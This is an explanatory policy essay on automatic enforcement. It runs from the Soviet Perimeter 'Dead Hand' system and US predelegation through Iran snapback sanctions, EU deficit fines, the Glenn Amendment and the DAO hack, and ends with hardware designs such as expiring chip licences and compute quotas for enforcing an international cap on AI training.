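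Their answer was a system called Perimeter, which some people called Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two men. Valery Yarynich was a Soviet colonel who helped to build it, and Bruce Blair was an American missile launch officer who became a researcher and interviewed its designers and operators. Combining Thompson's article with Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gives roughly this sequence:

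1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the top Soviet military body, switches the system on. It sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station, with part of the code that unlocks the missiles. A fail-safe system stops when it loses contact with its controllers, whereas a fail-deadly one strikes.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
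3. If the sensors find them, the equipment checks whether it still has a line to the General Staff. If it does, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down.
4. If the line is dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. That might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. The launch order goes out through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which take off by themselves.
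6. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast firing orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last part of this on 13 November 1984. American intelligence saw two long-range missiles take off 40 minutes apart and noticed nothing special about them. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent the fail-deadly message to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

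The test was good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the trigger, because the exercise did not include a real nuclear explosion or a dead General Staff. Witnesses disagree about whether a person or a circuit would have made the final decision.

### How much did people decide?

In Blair's 1993 account, people have very little to do. A small team at the radio station carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automatic. The missiles, including those on trucks, can fire without their local crews. Yarynich described the bunker crew's role quite differently. He told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the facility can launch, and he stressed the word "can".

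Other insiders had spoken earlier, in interviews that American researchers conducted for the US Defense Department. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interview records, which the government later declassified. Three of the interviewees discussed the Dead Hand, and their accounts can be compared with Yarynich's later one.

| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
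|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists; sensors start the command rockets and nobody needs to push a button |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former senior planner on the General Staff | Planners considered full automation and rejected it |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer who led the design | The chief of the General Staff turned it down and nobody built it |
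| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Former colonel who worked on Perimeter | The high command rejected several automatic designs; Perimeter needs a crew |

Surikov's evidence is somewhat credible because he was describing the rejection of his own project. He said that he and his staff had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin, who was the one witness to say that the automatic system was in place. Hines and colleagues do not resolve the contradiction. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than what the Soviet Union had built, or he may have meant only that nobody at the missile silos had to press anything.

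Danilevich was not wholly consistent either. He first described a rocket that would take off after a massive strike had shaken the ground and signal the remaining weapons to fire automatically. Later in the same interview, he called such automation "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war" and said the idea had not been put into practice. Hines and colleagues admit that their records are uneven in detail and that many of the Soviet witnesses were uncomfortable being interviewed.

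Still, three of the four insiders agree that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. The journalist David Hoffman reached the same conclusion in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a 2003 article that Slate quotes, Blair himself later wrote of "semi-automatic" retaliation and said that a single person deep in a mountain bunker would receive the authority to launch. Most likely, people remained in the bunker, and most of what followed their decision was automatic.

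The role of the command rockets is less certain. Blair describes them as firing the missiles directly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a review of the evidence on AI and nuclear risk, describes them as notifying commanders of an order to launch, which would put more people between the order and the launch. Horowitz also notes a dispute about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

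A person in the bunker might not have been much of a safeguard. Thompson suggested this to Yarynich, pointing out that the officer on duty would be alone or nearly alone, with every instrument showing that the enemy had just destroyed the country, and would be trained to follow a checklist. Yarynich replied that he could not say whether he would push the button himself. Horowitz cites experiments in which people followed an automated aid's advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators, and the bunker crew would have had no other indicators to consult.

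That doubt would hardly have weakened the threat, had anyone known about it. In Schelling's model, the worse the punishment, the less likely it needs to be to deter. If being destroyed is a thousand times worse than the gain from a successful first strike, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough. When the penalty is that large, an officer who might refuse to launch weakens deterrence very little and could prevent a catastrophe.

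The Soviet Union built most of the parts of a doomsday machine but, on the balance of the evidence, not the machine itself. Kahn's device would always be on, nobody could stop it, and it would kill everyone on purpose. The Soviet General Staff would switch Perimeter on only in a crisis. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered that it was not on. Perimeter's target was the United States, which makes it more like Kahn's Homicide Pact, although a full Soviet strike would have killed a great many people elsewhere. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) similarly compared Perimeter with the film. It noted that Perimeter had safeguards, but warned that such a system could still turn one accident into a nuclear holocaust.

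### Why did the Soviet Union keep it secret?

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret for years, which was the mistake Dr. Strangelove complained about. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time. Perimeter could have discouraged an American first strike, but it had no effect on American decisions because the people who would have made them did not know it existed.

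The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret partly out of habit, since it was secretive about nearly everything. It also had a practical reason, because if the Americans had known how Perimeter worked, they could have looked for ways to destroy or trick it. A state that wants to deter with an automatic system has to reveal enough about the system to be believed without showing an enemy how to disable it.

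The builders said Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Suppose radar shows an attack, with a 10% chance that it is real. Without Perimeter, leaders who wait run a 10% risk of dying without striking back. Some might launch to avoid that risk, despite a 90% chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. With Perimeter switched on, they can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on their surviving to order it.

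Waiting also gives them better evidence, because it is much easier to confirm that a nuclear bomb has exploded on their own territory than that a distant missile is on its way. False warnings were a real problem. Danilevich mentioned some caused by flocks of geese, and in 1983 a Soviet officer rightly dismissed a satellite report of American missiles. Thompson told the public broadcaster NPR, in an interview that KPBS carries, that on balance Perimeter probably made everyone safer.

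The argument is sound in principle, but the evidence that Perimeter restrained anyone is weak. It comes from Zheleznyakov and Yarynich, speaking about 25 years later, and Yarynich was clearly proud of the system. The host of the NPR interview wondered why the Soviet Union had not also advertised it as a deterrent, as the United States did with its missile defence programme. By 2009, Yarynich himself thought Russia should make it public.

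Korobushin, however, said the main aim of the Soviet control system was to launch as soon as the other side's missiles took off. An order needed only 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and Hines and colleagues record him citing missiles that could be ready in 60 seconds. Surikov also said well-informed leaders did not trust Soviet forces to survive an attack and respond effectively. Such leaders might well have distrusted Perimeter too. The Soviet Union evidently kept the option of launching on warning, but nobody can say which option its leaders would have chosen.

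The Soviet Union publicly insisted that it would answer any use of nuclear weapons against it, even a single one, with a full nuclear response. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues in his interview that this was propaganda, and that the leaders would have gathered to discuss what to do. Moscow kept the largely automatic system it did have secret, so any American officials who disbelieved the public threat had no way to take that system into account.

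### Why did the United States rely on people?

The United States also faced the risk of a surprise attack on its leaders, and dealt with it mainly by predelegation, giving officers authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Blair calls this the American version of the doomsday machine, relying more on people and less on equipment. Military commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are almost the same conditions that Perimeter checked. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed that they were still in force in 1993.

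From 1961 to 1990 the U.S. Air Force also kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times. Its crew could contact the missile silos and give the launch order if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. According to Thompson, it never joined them into one automatic system, because it feared an accident. Unlike the Soviet Union, it told its rival about the aircraft.

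Each side could easily misread what the other had built. Danilevich said that the Soviet command rockets copied an American system, and at first he described the American one as automatic too. His interviewer pointed out that somebody had to press a button to launch the American rockets. A state may automate more because it wrongly believes that its rival already has.

Predelegation moves the decision from the president to officers who are more likely to survive. They might still hesitate, so retaliation is a little less certain than with a machine. But predelegation also lets more people start a war, which is how the crisis begins in *Dr. Strangelove*. Blair wanted the president to revoke any such authority and to take nuclear forces off high alert.

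In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses decided in advance.

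Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so leaders did not have to decide quickly. But Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system fast enough to keep up with an attack in progress, so it would have had to act on warnings, which are more prone to false alarms. In the inequality above, *D* would be just as large and *q* would probably be higher.

The proposal gained little support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's work on AI, said that nuclear command and control was the one area in which he would hesitate to use it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association objected in 2020 that AI systems were too prone to error for the task. Horowitz gives a reason to expect errors in any AI system for detecting nuclear attacks. Engineers would have to train it on simulations because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from.

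The United States, by contrast, promised in the Defense Department's 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China have also said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions.

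### Who would be tempted to automate?

Horowitz suggests that the temptation to automate depends mainly on how much a state trusts its second strike. A government that expects to be able to retaliate after any attack gains little from automation and takes on the risk of its errors, but one that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may accept an unreliable machine in exchange for speed. He names North Korea and Pakistan as states that may have this fear. He sees a similar motive in Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, because Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces.

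Kahn had made the related point in 1960 that a state with no fear of surprise attack can hold back, and that its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fire hastily. The Soviet evidence fits fairly well too. Surikov, who designed the automatic trigger, also described how little the leadership trusted its forces to survive. By 1992 Danilevich thought that systems like the Dead Hand no longer made any difference, because the country had several separate command centres, as well as mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy. A tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage.

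North Korea is a current case, and it has made its threat public. Under its published rules, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, in the wording given by Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (2026). South Korea's government released the text of the North's latest constitution on 5 May 2026. The constitution formalises nuclear command and control, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), and probably combines amendments from several years.

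"Automatically" seems to mean something closer to predelegation than to a machine. According to Babel's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, the constitution in effect lets the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim Jong Un appoints, decide on retaliation under delegated authority. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that the aim may be to deter South Korea or the United States from trying to kill the leadership. Babel links the change to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, both earlier in the year. If that is right, fear of losing the second strike pushed North Korea toward a more automatic threat, but the regime still left the decision to a person.

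The thesis is hard to test on so few cases. Horowitz explains some of them differently, suggesting that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot turn against them. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies that worry about American power, so either motive could explain their behaviour. The rejection of Surikov's trigger also fits the thesis poorly, because Soviet leaders refused full automation at a time when they were badly frightened. Horowitz stresses that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that militaries want reliable weapons, and these motives may often be stronger than fear.

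States can also lose confidence in their ability to strike back after a first attack. Horowitz considers whether AI could help track mobile missiles and submarines, the weapons states rely on to survive such an attack. He doubts this will work soon, because submarines are hard to follow and a missile launcher can move before a strike arrives. But automation looks more attractive to a government that believes its weapons have become easy to find, even if they haven't.

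The same logic may apply to a cap on AI. A government that expects to be able to punish its rival effectively even after the rival has trained a forbidden model can investigate before deciding how to respond. If it expects the new model to leave it helpless, it is in much the same position as the Soviet planners of 1983 and will find an automatic trigger more appealing.

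## What happened when states wrote automatic penalties into law?

No state has ever used a doomsday machine, but several have written milder penalties into law that were supposed to apply automatically. Their record is a better test of whether governments can give up the choice of whether to punish. The table covers three sets of rules made by states, one of which was used twice, and a computer program that nobody was supposed to be able to overrule.

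| Case | Trigger | Who could stop the penalty | How long the rule held |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | A complaint by one state in the nuclear deal | The Security Council, by a resolution that no permanent member vetoed | Sanctions returned on time, but Russia and China never accepted them |
| EU deficit rules, 2003 | A vote by finance ministers | Any minority big enough to block the vote | It failed before the first penalty |
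| EU deficit rules, 2016 | A finding that a state had not acted on its deficit | The European Commission, by recommending no fine, or a large majority of ministers | Four weeks |
| US Glenn Amendment, 1998 | A nuclear test | Congress, by passing a new law | Nine weeks until the first exemption |
| The DAO, 2016 | Any request that met the program's conditions | In theory, nobody | 33 days |

### How one complaint restored the sanctions on Iran

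In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions in return. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. The deal dealt with this through snapback, a rule under which penalties return by default unless a vote stops them. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and works as follows:

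1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure to keep the deal's commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained can stop the process by reporting that the parties have settled the matter.

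Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls this a "reverse veto", because any permanent member can restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted.

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four of its 15 members in favour and nine against (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions by six months and lost by the same margin (Massoud 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The sanctions returned on 27 September. Under the Council's usual procedure, Russia or China could have blocked them with a veto, even if the other 13 members had wanted them.

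The Europeans could choose when to complain, and they waited a long time. International inspectors had verified since July 2019 that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that by 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the limit. The three governments had some reason to hold back. The United States had left the deal first, in 2018, and Iran had warned that it would stop keeping its own commitments if the sanctions returned. But the power to complain was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The governments started the 30-day process about three weeks before it would have been too late to finish it, so the deadline probably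 influenced the timing more than any particular violation did.

The resolution also left room for dispute over who could trigger snapback. The United States tried to do so in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that it had "a fixed right" to trigger snapback because the resolution named it as a participant. The remaining parties and the Council's president disagreed. The United States declared the sanctions back in force anyway, but the UN Secretary-General declined to act because of the uncertainty, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

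Russia and China made a similar argument in 2025, when they wrote with Iran that the European complaint was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. UN staff notified member states that the sanctions applied again. Both sides cite the same resolution, and no court has settled the question.

The sanctions returned by default, but without the means of enforcing them. The committee that oversees them works by consensus, and in June 2026 it still had no chair, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April, China and Russia had rejected the candidates for its panel of experts. The panel's mandate ran for only one year, and renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China vetoed on 17 September 2026 despite support from 11 members, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto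 US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported. The drafters in 2015 had prevented a veto of the sanctions' return but not of the monitoring. Two weeks after the veto, the United States was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Some states may be ignoring the sanctions. The US government said that Russia breached them in January 2026 by giving Iran attack helicopters, according to an editorial from the American state broadcaster VOA. The US is a rival of Russia, and there is no longer a panel that might have checked the accusation.

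It is hard to tell how much the sanctions hurt Iran. Darya Dolzikova of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expected "limited material impact" because most of the economic pressure came from separate American sanctions, according to The Common Sense's *UN Sanctions Return on Iran as Legitimacy of Global Order Questioned*. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 has since obscured any effect they had. The sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits.

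### How EU governments excused each other

Countries that use the euro share the risks of each other's borrowing. Under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, a euro country whose budget deficit exceeds 3% of GDP has to reduce it by a deadline, and may have to pay a fine if it keeps failing to. The limit is a number, as a FLOP cap would be. Under the original pact, though, a large majority of finance ministers had to approve every step toward a fine.

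France and Germany both broke the limit, although Germany had been the main force behind the Pact. On 25 November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the ministers to take the last step before sanctions. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, explain that this step needed the support of two-thirds of the euro countries, not counting the accused. The vote failed, mainly because governments that were in trouble over their deficits, or expected to be, backed each other. The ministers then suspended both procedures and gave the two countries until 2005 to get back under the limit.

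The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice and won only in part. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the agreement to put the procedures on hold, because the ministers had departed from their own rules. But it could not annul their failure to reach a majority, since a failed vote is not a decision. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the ministers still had "the last word" on fines.

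The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011) gives the Commission 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP once ministers find that a euro country has taken no effective action. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, meaning a large weighted majority, rejects it within 10 days. This reversed the default, so a few friendly governments could no longer block a fine by withholding their votes. However, the same article lets the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or a "reasoned request" from the country.

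The first serious test came in 2016. On 12 July the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough, which legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. On 27 July it recommended cancelling them (European Commission, *Stability and Growth Pact*, 2016), and in August the ministers agreed.

The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), whose title describes it as "imposing a fine on Portugal", cancels a fine of about €359 million. It rejects the strongest grounds for leniency, finding no exceptional economic circumstances and concluding that Portugal could pay the fine and still correct its deficit. It cancels the fine instead because of Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its new promises.

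The threat of a fine may still have had some effect. Portugal promised to tighten its 2017 budget by an extra 0.25% of GDP, about €450 million on the previous year's figures, which was more than the fine. This was only a promise, not a payment, and the EU had already recommended all of that tightening. But Portugal had to offer something to avoid a penalty that would otherwise have taken effect by default, whereas in 2003 France and Germany could rely on a blocked vote to avoid one.

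### How American farmers opened the first gap in the Glenn Amendment

The Glenn Amendment, a US law, gave the president much less discretion than the EU's rules gave the Commission. If any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers set off a nuclear device, the president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, stop American banks from lending to its government, and oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The president could delay the sanctions for about a month but could not waive them.

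India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested its own on 28 May, and Clinton sanctioned it two days later. The threat failed to deter Pakistan even though the United States had just carried it out against India, so doubts about its credibility can hardly explain Pakistan's decision. Pakistan cared more about matching India, and it had less to lose because the United States had already cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990.

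The sanctions soon hurt Americans too. Pakistan was a major buyer of American wheat and paid for much of it with credit that the law now blocked. On 14 July Congress exempted food credits, one day before Pakistan was due to take bids for a large wheat purchase. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton began to do so in November. In 1999 Congress made the waiver power permanent. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the 11 September attacks. Neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons or signed the treaty banning nuclear tests.

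The trigger worked well, mainly because a nuclear test is so hard to deny. Clinton could not have claimed that none had taken place in May 1998. An older law, the Pressler Amendment of 1985, had a trigger that was much easier to avoid. It cut off aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1990, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. For most of that time, they did so because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

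### How the users of Ethereum undid a program that nobody could overrule

All these rules relied on officials. Ethereum, a network that runs the digital currency ether, is a useful comparison because its programs can move money without officials. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of a shared record, called a blockchain, and run programs called smart contracts. Once a contract is in place, it pays out whenever somebody meets its conditions, and no instruction from a bank or court can stop it.

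The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as one of these contracts. It raised ether worth about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Under its published terms, the code overrode any conflicting description in ordinary language.

The code had a flaw that made the contract send an investor's withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June somebody used a program that repeatedly asked for another payment during that gap, and the contract paid each time. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Some users argued that it was not theft, since the code allowed it and the code was the agreement.

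The thief could not spend the ether at once, because the contract held withdrawals of this type for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write software that would move the ether into an account from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the network switched to this software. The old transactions stayed in the record, but a one-off change overrode their result. A minority refused on principle and kept running the network without the change, and their version became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

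No single user could have reversed the theft, but the contract ran on software that people had chosen to install, and enough of them disliked the outcome to switch to different software. Many users also had a stake in getting the ether back, because the fund held a large share of all ether. Smaller thefts on Ethereum have generally not been reversed.

### Where did the discretion go?

When states automated one of the five steps of enforcement, people could still use discretion at another. The Europeans chose when to accuse Iran, and Russia and China chose whether to apply the sanctions. The 2011 reform took the decision away from finance ministers but gave the Commission a say over the size of the fine. Congress gave up control over when the Glenn sanctions began but regained control over when they ended. Even if an AI system had lodged the complaint against Iran, Russia and China could still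 have refused to apply the sanctions.

Power is part of the explanation. France and Germany escaped penalties in 2003, and the United States eased its own law as soon as it hurt American farmers. But Portugal escaped too, and it is not a powerful state. It had fellow members who might one day need the same leniency. Iran had powerful friends who could weaken the sanctions, but with only four votes it could not stop them from returning. Under an AI cap between the United States and China, the accused would also be one of the two main enforcers, which is a stronger position than any of these violators had.

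Some of the rules still changed the bargaining. Before the Iran sanctions returned, the Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The Europeans had leverage because the sanctions would return by default, but Iran did not accept terms that satisfied them. A reverse veto in an AI cap would probably give the accuser similar leverage.

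A penalty deters a state less if the state expects it to be lifted early. In the earlier game, State A gains 5 points by cheating and loses 15 if it bears the full penalty. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over the planned length of the sanctions. If A expects State B to lift them after a third of that time, it expects to lose 5 points, which equals its gain from cheating. If A expects them to end sooner, it will cheat even if it is certain that they will be imposed.

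These cases cannot show how often automatic penalties fail. There are few of them, and they are famous largely because something went wrong. A government that cut its deficit for fear of a fine, or decided against a nuclear test because of the Glenn Amendment, would not be among them.

Some automatic penalties are also fairly routine. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the Assembly excuses it. Iran lost its vote in 2021 and again in 2022. But when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s, the Assembly went almost an entire session without formal votes to avoid enforcing the rule against them. This case fits the pattern, although, like the others, it was hand-picked.

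### Would a machine that acts physically be different?

One weakness of sanctions is that governments can refuse to apply them. Russia, for example, can tell its companies to ignore a UN resolution. A device that disabled a violator's equipment would remove this weakness, because the equipment would stay off even if a government denied that the penalty was legal. The device would also act before the violator's friends could organise a vote or its trading partners could complain.

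The DAO case suggests that this advantage may not last. The contract acted by itself, but people overturned the result by changing the software it ran on. Governments could do the same to a device if they controlled its software or the keys that restart it. A state that expects to want mercy later could also insist on an override before it signs.

Lost time, unlike money, cannot be returned. Ethereum's users could return the ether because it was only an entry in a record and the thief had not yet spent it. If a device halts a training run for 33 days, a later pardon lets the run resume from a saved copy but does not give the 33 days back. A physical penalty could therefore keep some of its force even if both governments eventually forgave every violation. In the game, the irreversible part of the penalty would have to exceed 5 points to deter A.

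Destroying the equipment would make that part much larger, since no legislature can waive the destruction of a chip. It would also leave no remedy for a false trigger. The DAO's investors got their money back only because the contract delayed the thief's withdrawal.

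## How could computer chips shut down when a limit is broken?

The main proposals for stopping AI chips after a violation fall into five groups. They differ in what somebody checks, who can let the chips run, and what happens if nobody acts.

| Mechanism | What the device or inspector checks | Who can let the chips run | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware licence | Whether the chip holds an unused, signed permission | The regulator with the signing key | Chips stop when the permission runs out |
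| Compute quota | How many operations have gone into a model | Whoever sets the limit | Chips run up to the limit, then block the job |
| Workload approval | The code, data and planned size of a training run | Every state whose approval the agreement requires | The run never starts |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Whatever the current rules require | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | The rules expire, and chips stop or keep only basic functions |
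| Power cut-off | Whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing | The data centre's operator | Chips keep running |

An expiring permission resembles the snapback rule on Iran, because a government that wants to forgive a violation must act to stop the penalty. With a power cut-off, by contrast, the chips keep running unless someone throws the switch, and that person may prefer not to.

### Licences that run out

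A chip can be made to stop or slow down unless it has a valid hardware licence, which is a signed permission that expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to produce signatures.

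When the chip starts up, it checks for a licence that has the chip's identity, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before. It permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and then counts down the cycles the licence allows. At zero it checks for another licence, and if there is none it stops computing. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

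A simple "off" command would be less reliable than licensing. It would never reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*), and the chip's owner could block it (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). If the owner blocks messages to a licensed chip, its permission to operate runs out.

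Petrie's 2025 design builds the lock into the chip. Thousands of small circuits scattered across it would each control a minor but essential operation and need their own permission. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Anyone using the chip without a licence would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits next to them.

### One licence through a year

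Suppose State A has a data centre with 50,000 H100s, and that a joint office issues licences that last about a month. The events and the rule in step 4 are invented, but the licences work as they do in Petrie's firmware design.

1. **Issue, 1 January.** The operator sends the office a list of its chips. The office signs a licence for each one, allowing about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles.
2. **Use, January to July.** The operator loads new licences every month. Before signing them, the office asks for proof that the chips have used up the old ones, so that the operator cannot build up a reserve.
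3. **Suspected breach, 10 August.** Inspectors compare the jobs that the operator declared for July with the chips' total capacity, and cannot account for 2% of it.
4. **Non-renewal, 11 August.** The agreement forbids new licences for any site with an unexplained gap that large. The August licences remain valid.
5. **Shutdown, 31 August.** The licences run out and the chips stop.
6. **Restoration, 31 October.** Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs and find that the operator had mislabelled a large weather simulation. The office signs new licences, and the chips resume from saved copies of their work.

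A 2% gap could justify two months of shutdown. This data centre could perform about 50 times the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in a month, so 2% of its monthly capacity is enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need records with a gap smaller than 2% to rule one out.

The shutdown also came three weeks after the inspectors noticed the gap, whereas a run just over the cap would take about 14 hours. Monthly licences would therefore shut down the chips only after a small breach had succeeded, though they could interrupt a run a hundred times larger, which would take about two months. Daily licences would act faster, but a day-long communications failure would shut down every chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact or even carry new licences to the site on storage devices.

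People decided that the gap was real and, later, that the explanation was good enough, although nobody at the office had to decide to punish State A.

### Counting operations and approving jobs

A licence that counts clock cycles cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather simulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective compute quota, enforced by hardware that counts operations and halts a run before it passes the limit.

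They concede that a developer could get around a limit on each chip by splitting the work across many chips. If 50,000 chips share a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, each performs only 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes about 14 hours. A lifetime limit low enough to prevent this would stop every chip within a day, including those used for harmless work.

The count therefore has to follow the model from chip to chip. In a scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues quote, each chip attaches a receipt to its partial results, recording how much computation went into them. The next chip adds its own computation to the total and passes the receipt on. A chip can then refuse to run any step that would take the total over the limit.

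The receipts don't help once results leave the system. A developer could train several models just under the limit and combine them on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would help the developer more than a tenfold increase in compute, so negotiators could allow for it by setting a lower limit.

Workload approval happens before a run begins, so even a 14-hour run could not finish before being checked. Under the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities.

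The same draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prevent a training run by withholding approval, but either could also block the deactivation of a suspect's chips. The approval requirement would therefore constrain the two states much more than remote deactivation would.

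Chips could also block a large run until every required government has signed its approval. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this as speculative. No prototype exists, and it is unclear what should happen if a government does not reply. If a missing reply counts as a refusal, either state can delay its rival's lawful research by ignoring the request.

### Rules inside a sealed box

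Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce licences, quotas and approvals with the same equipment. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can monitor everything going into or out of the chip and block what the rules forbid. The design would be public, so both states could inspect it. The processor might need an update every three months or so, and would stop the chip if none arrived.

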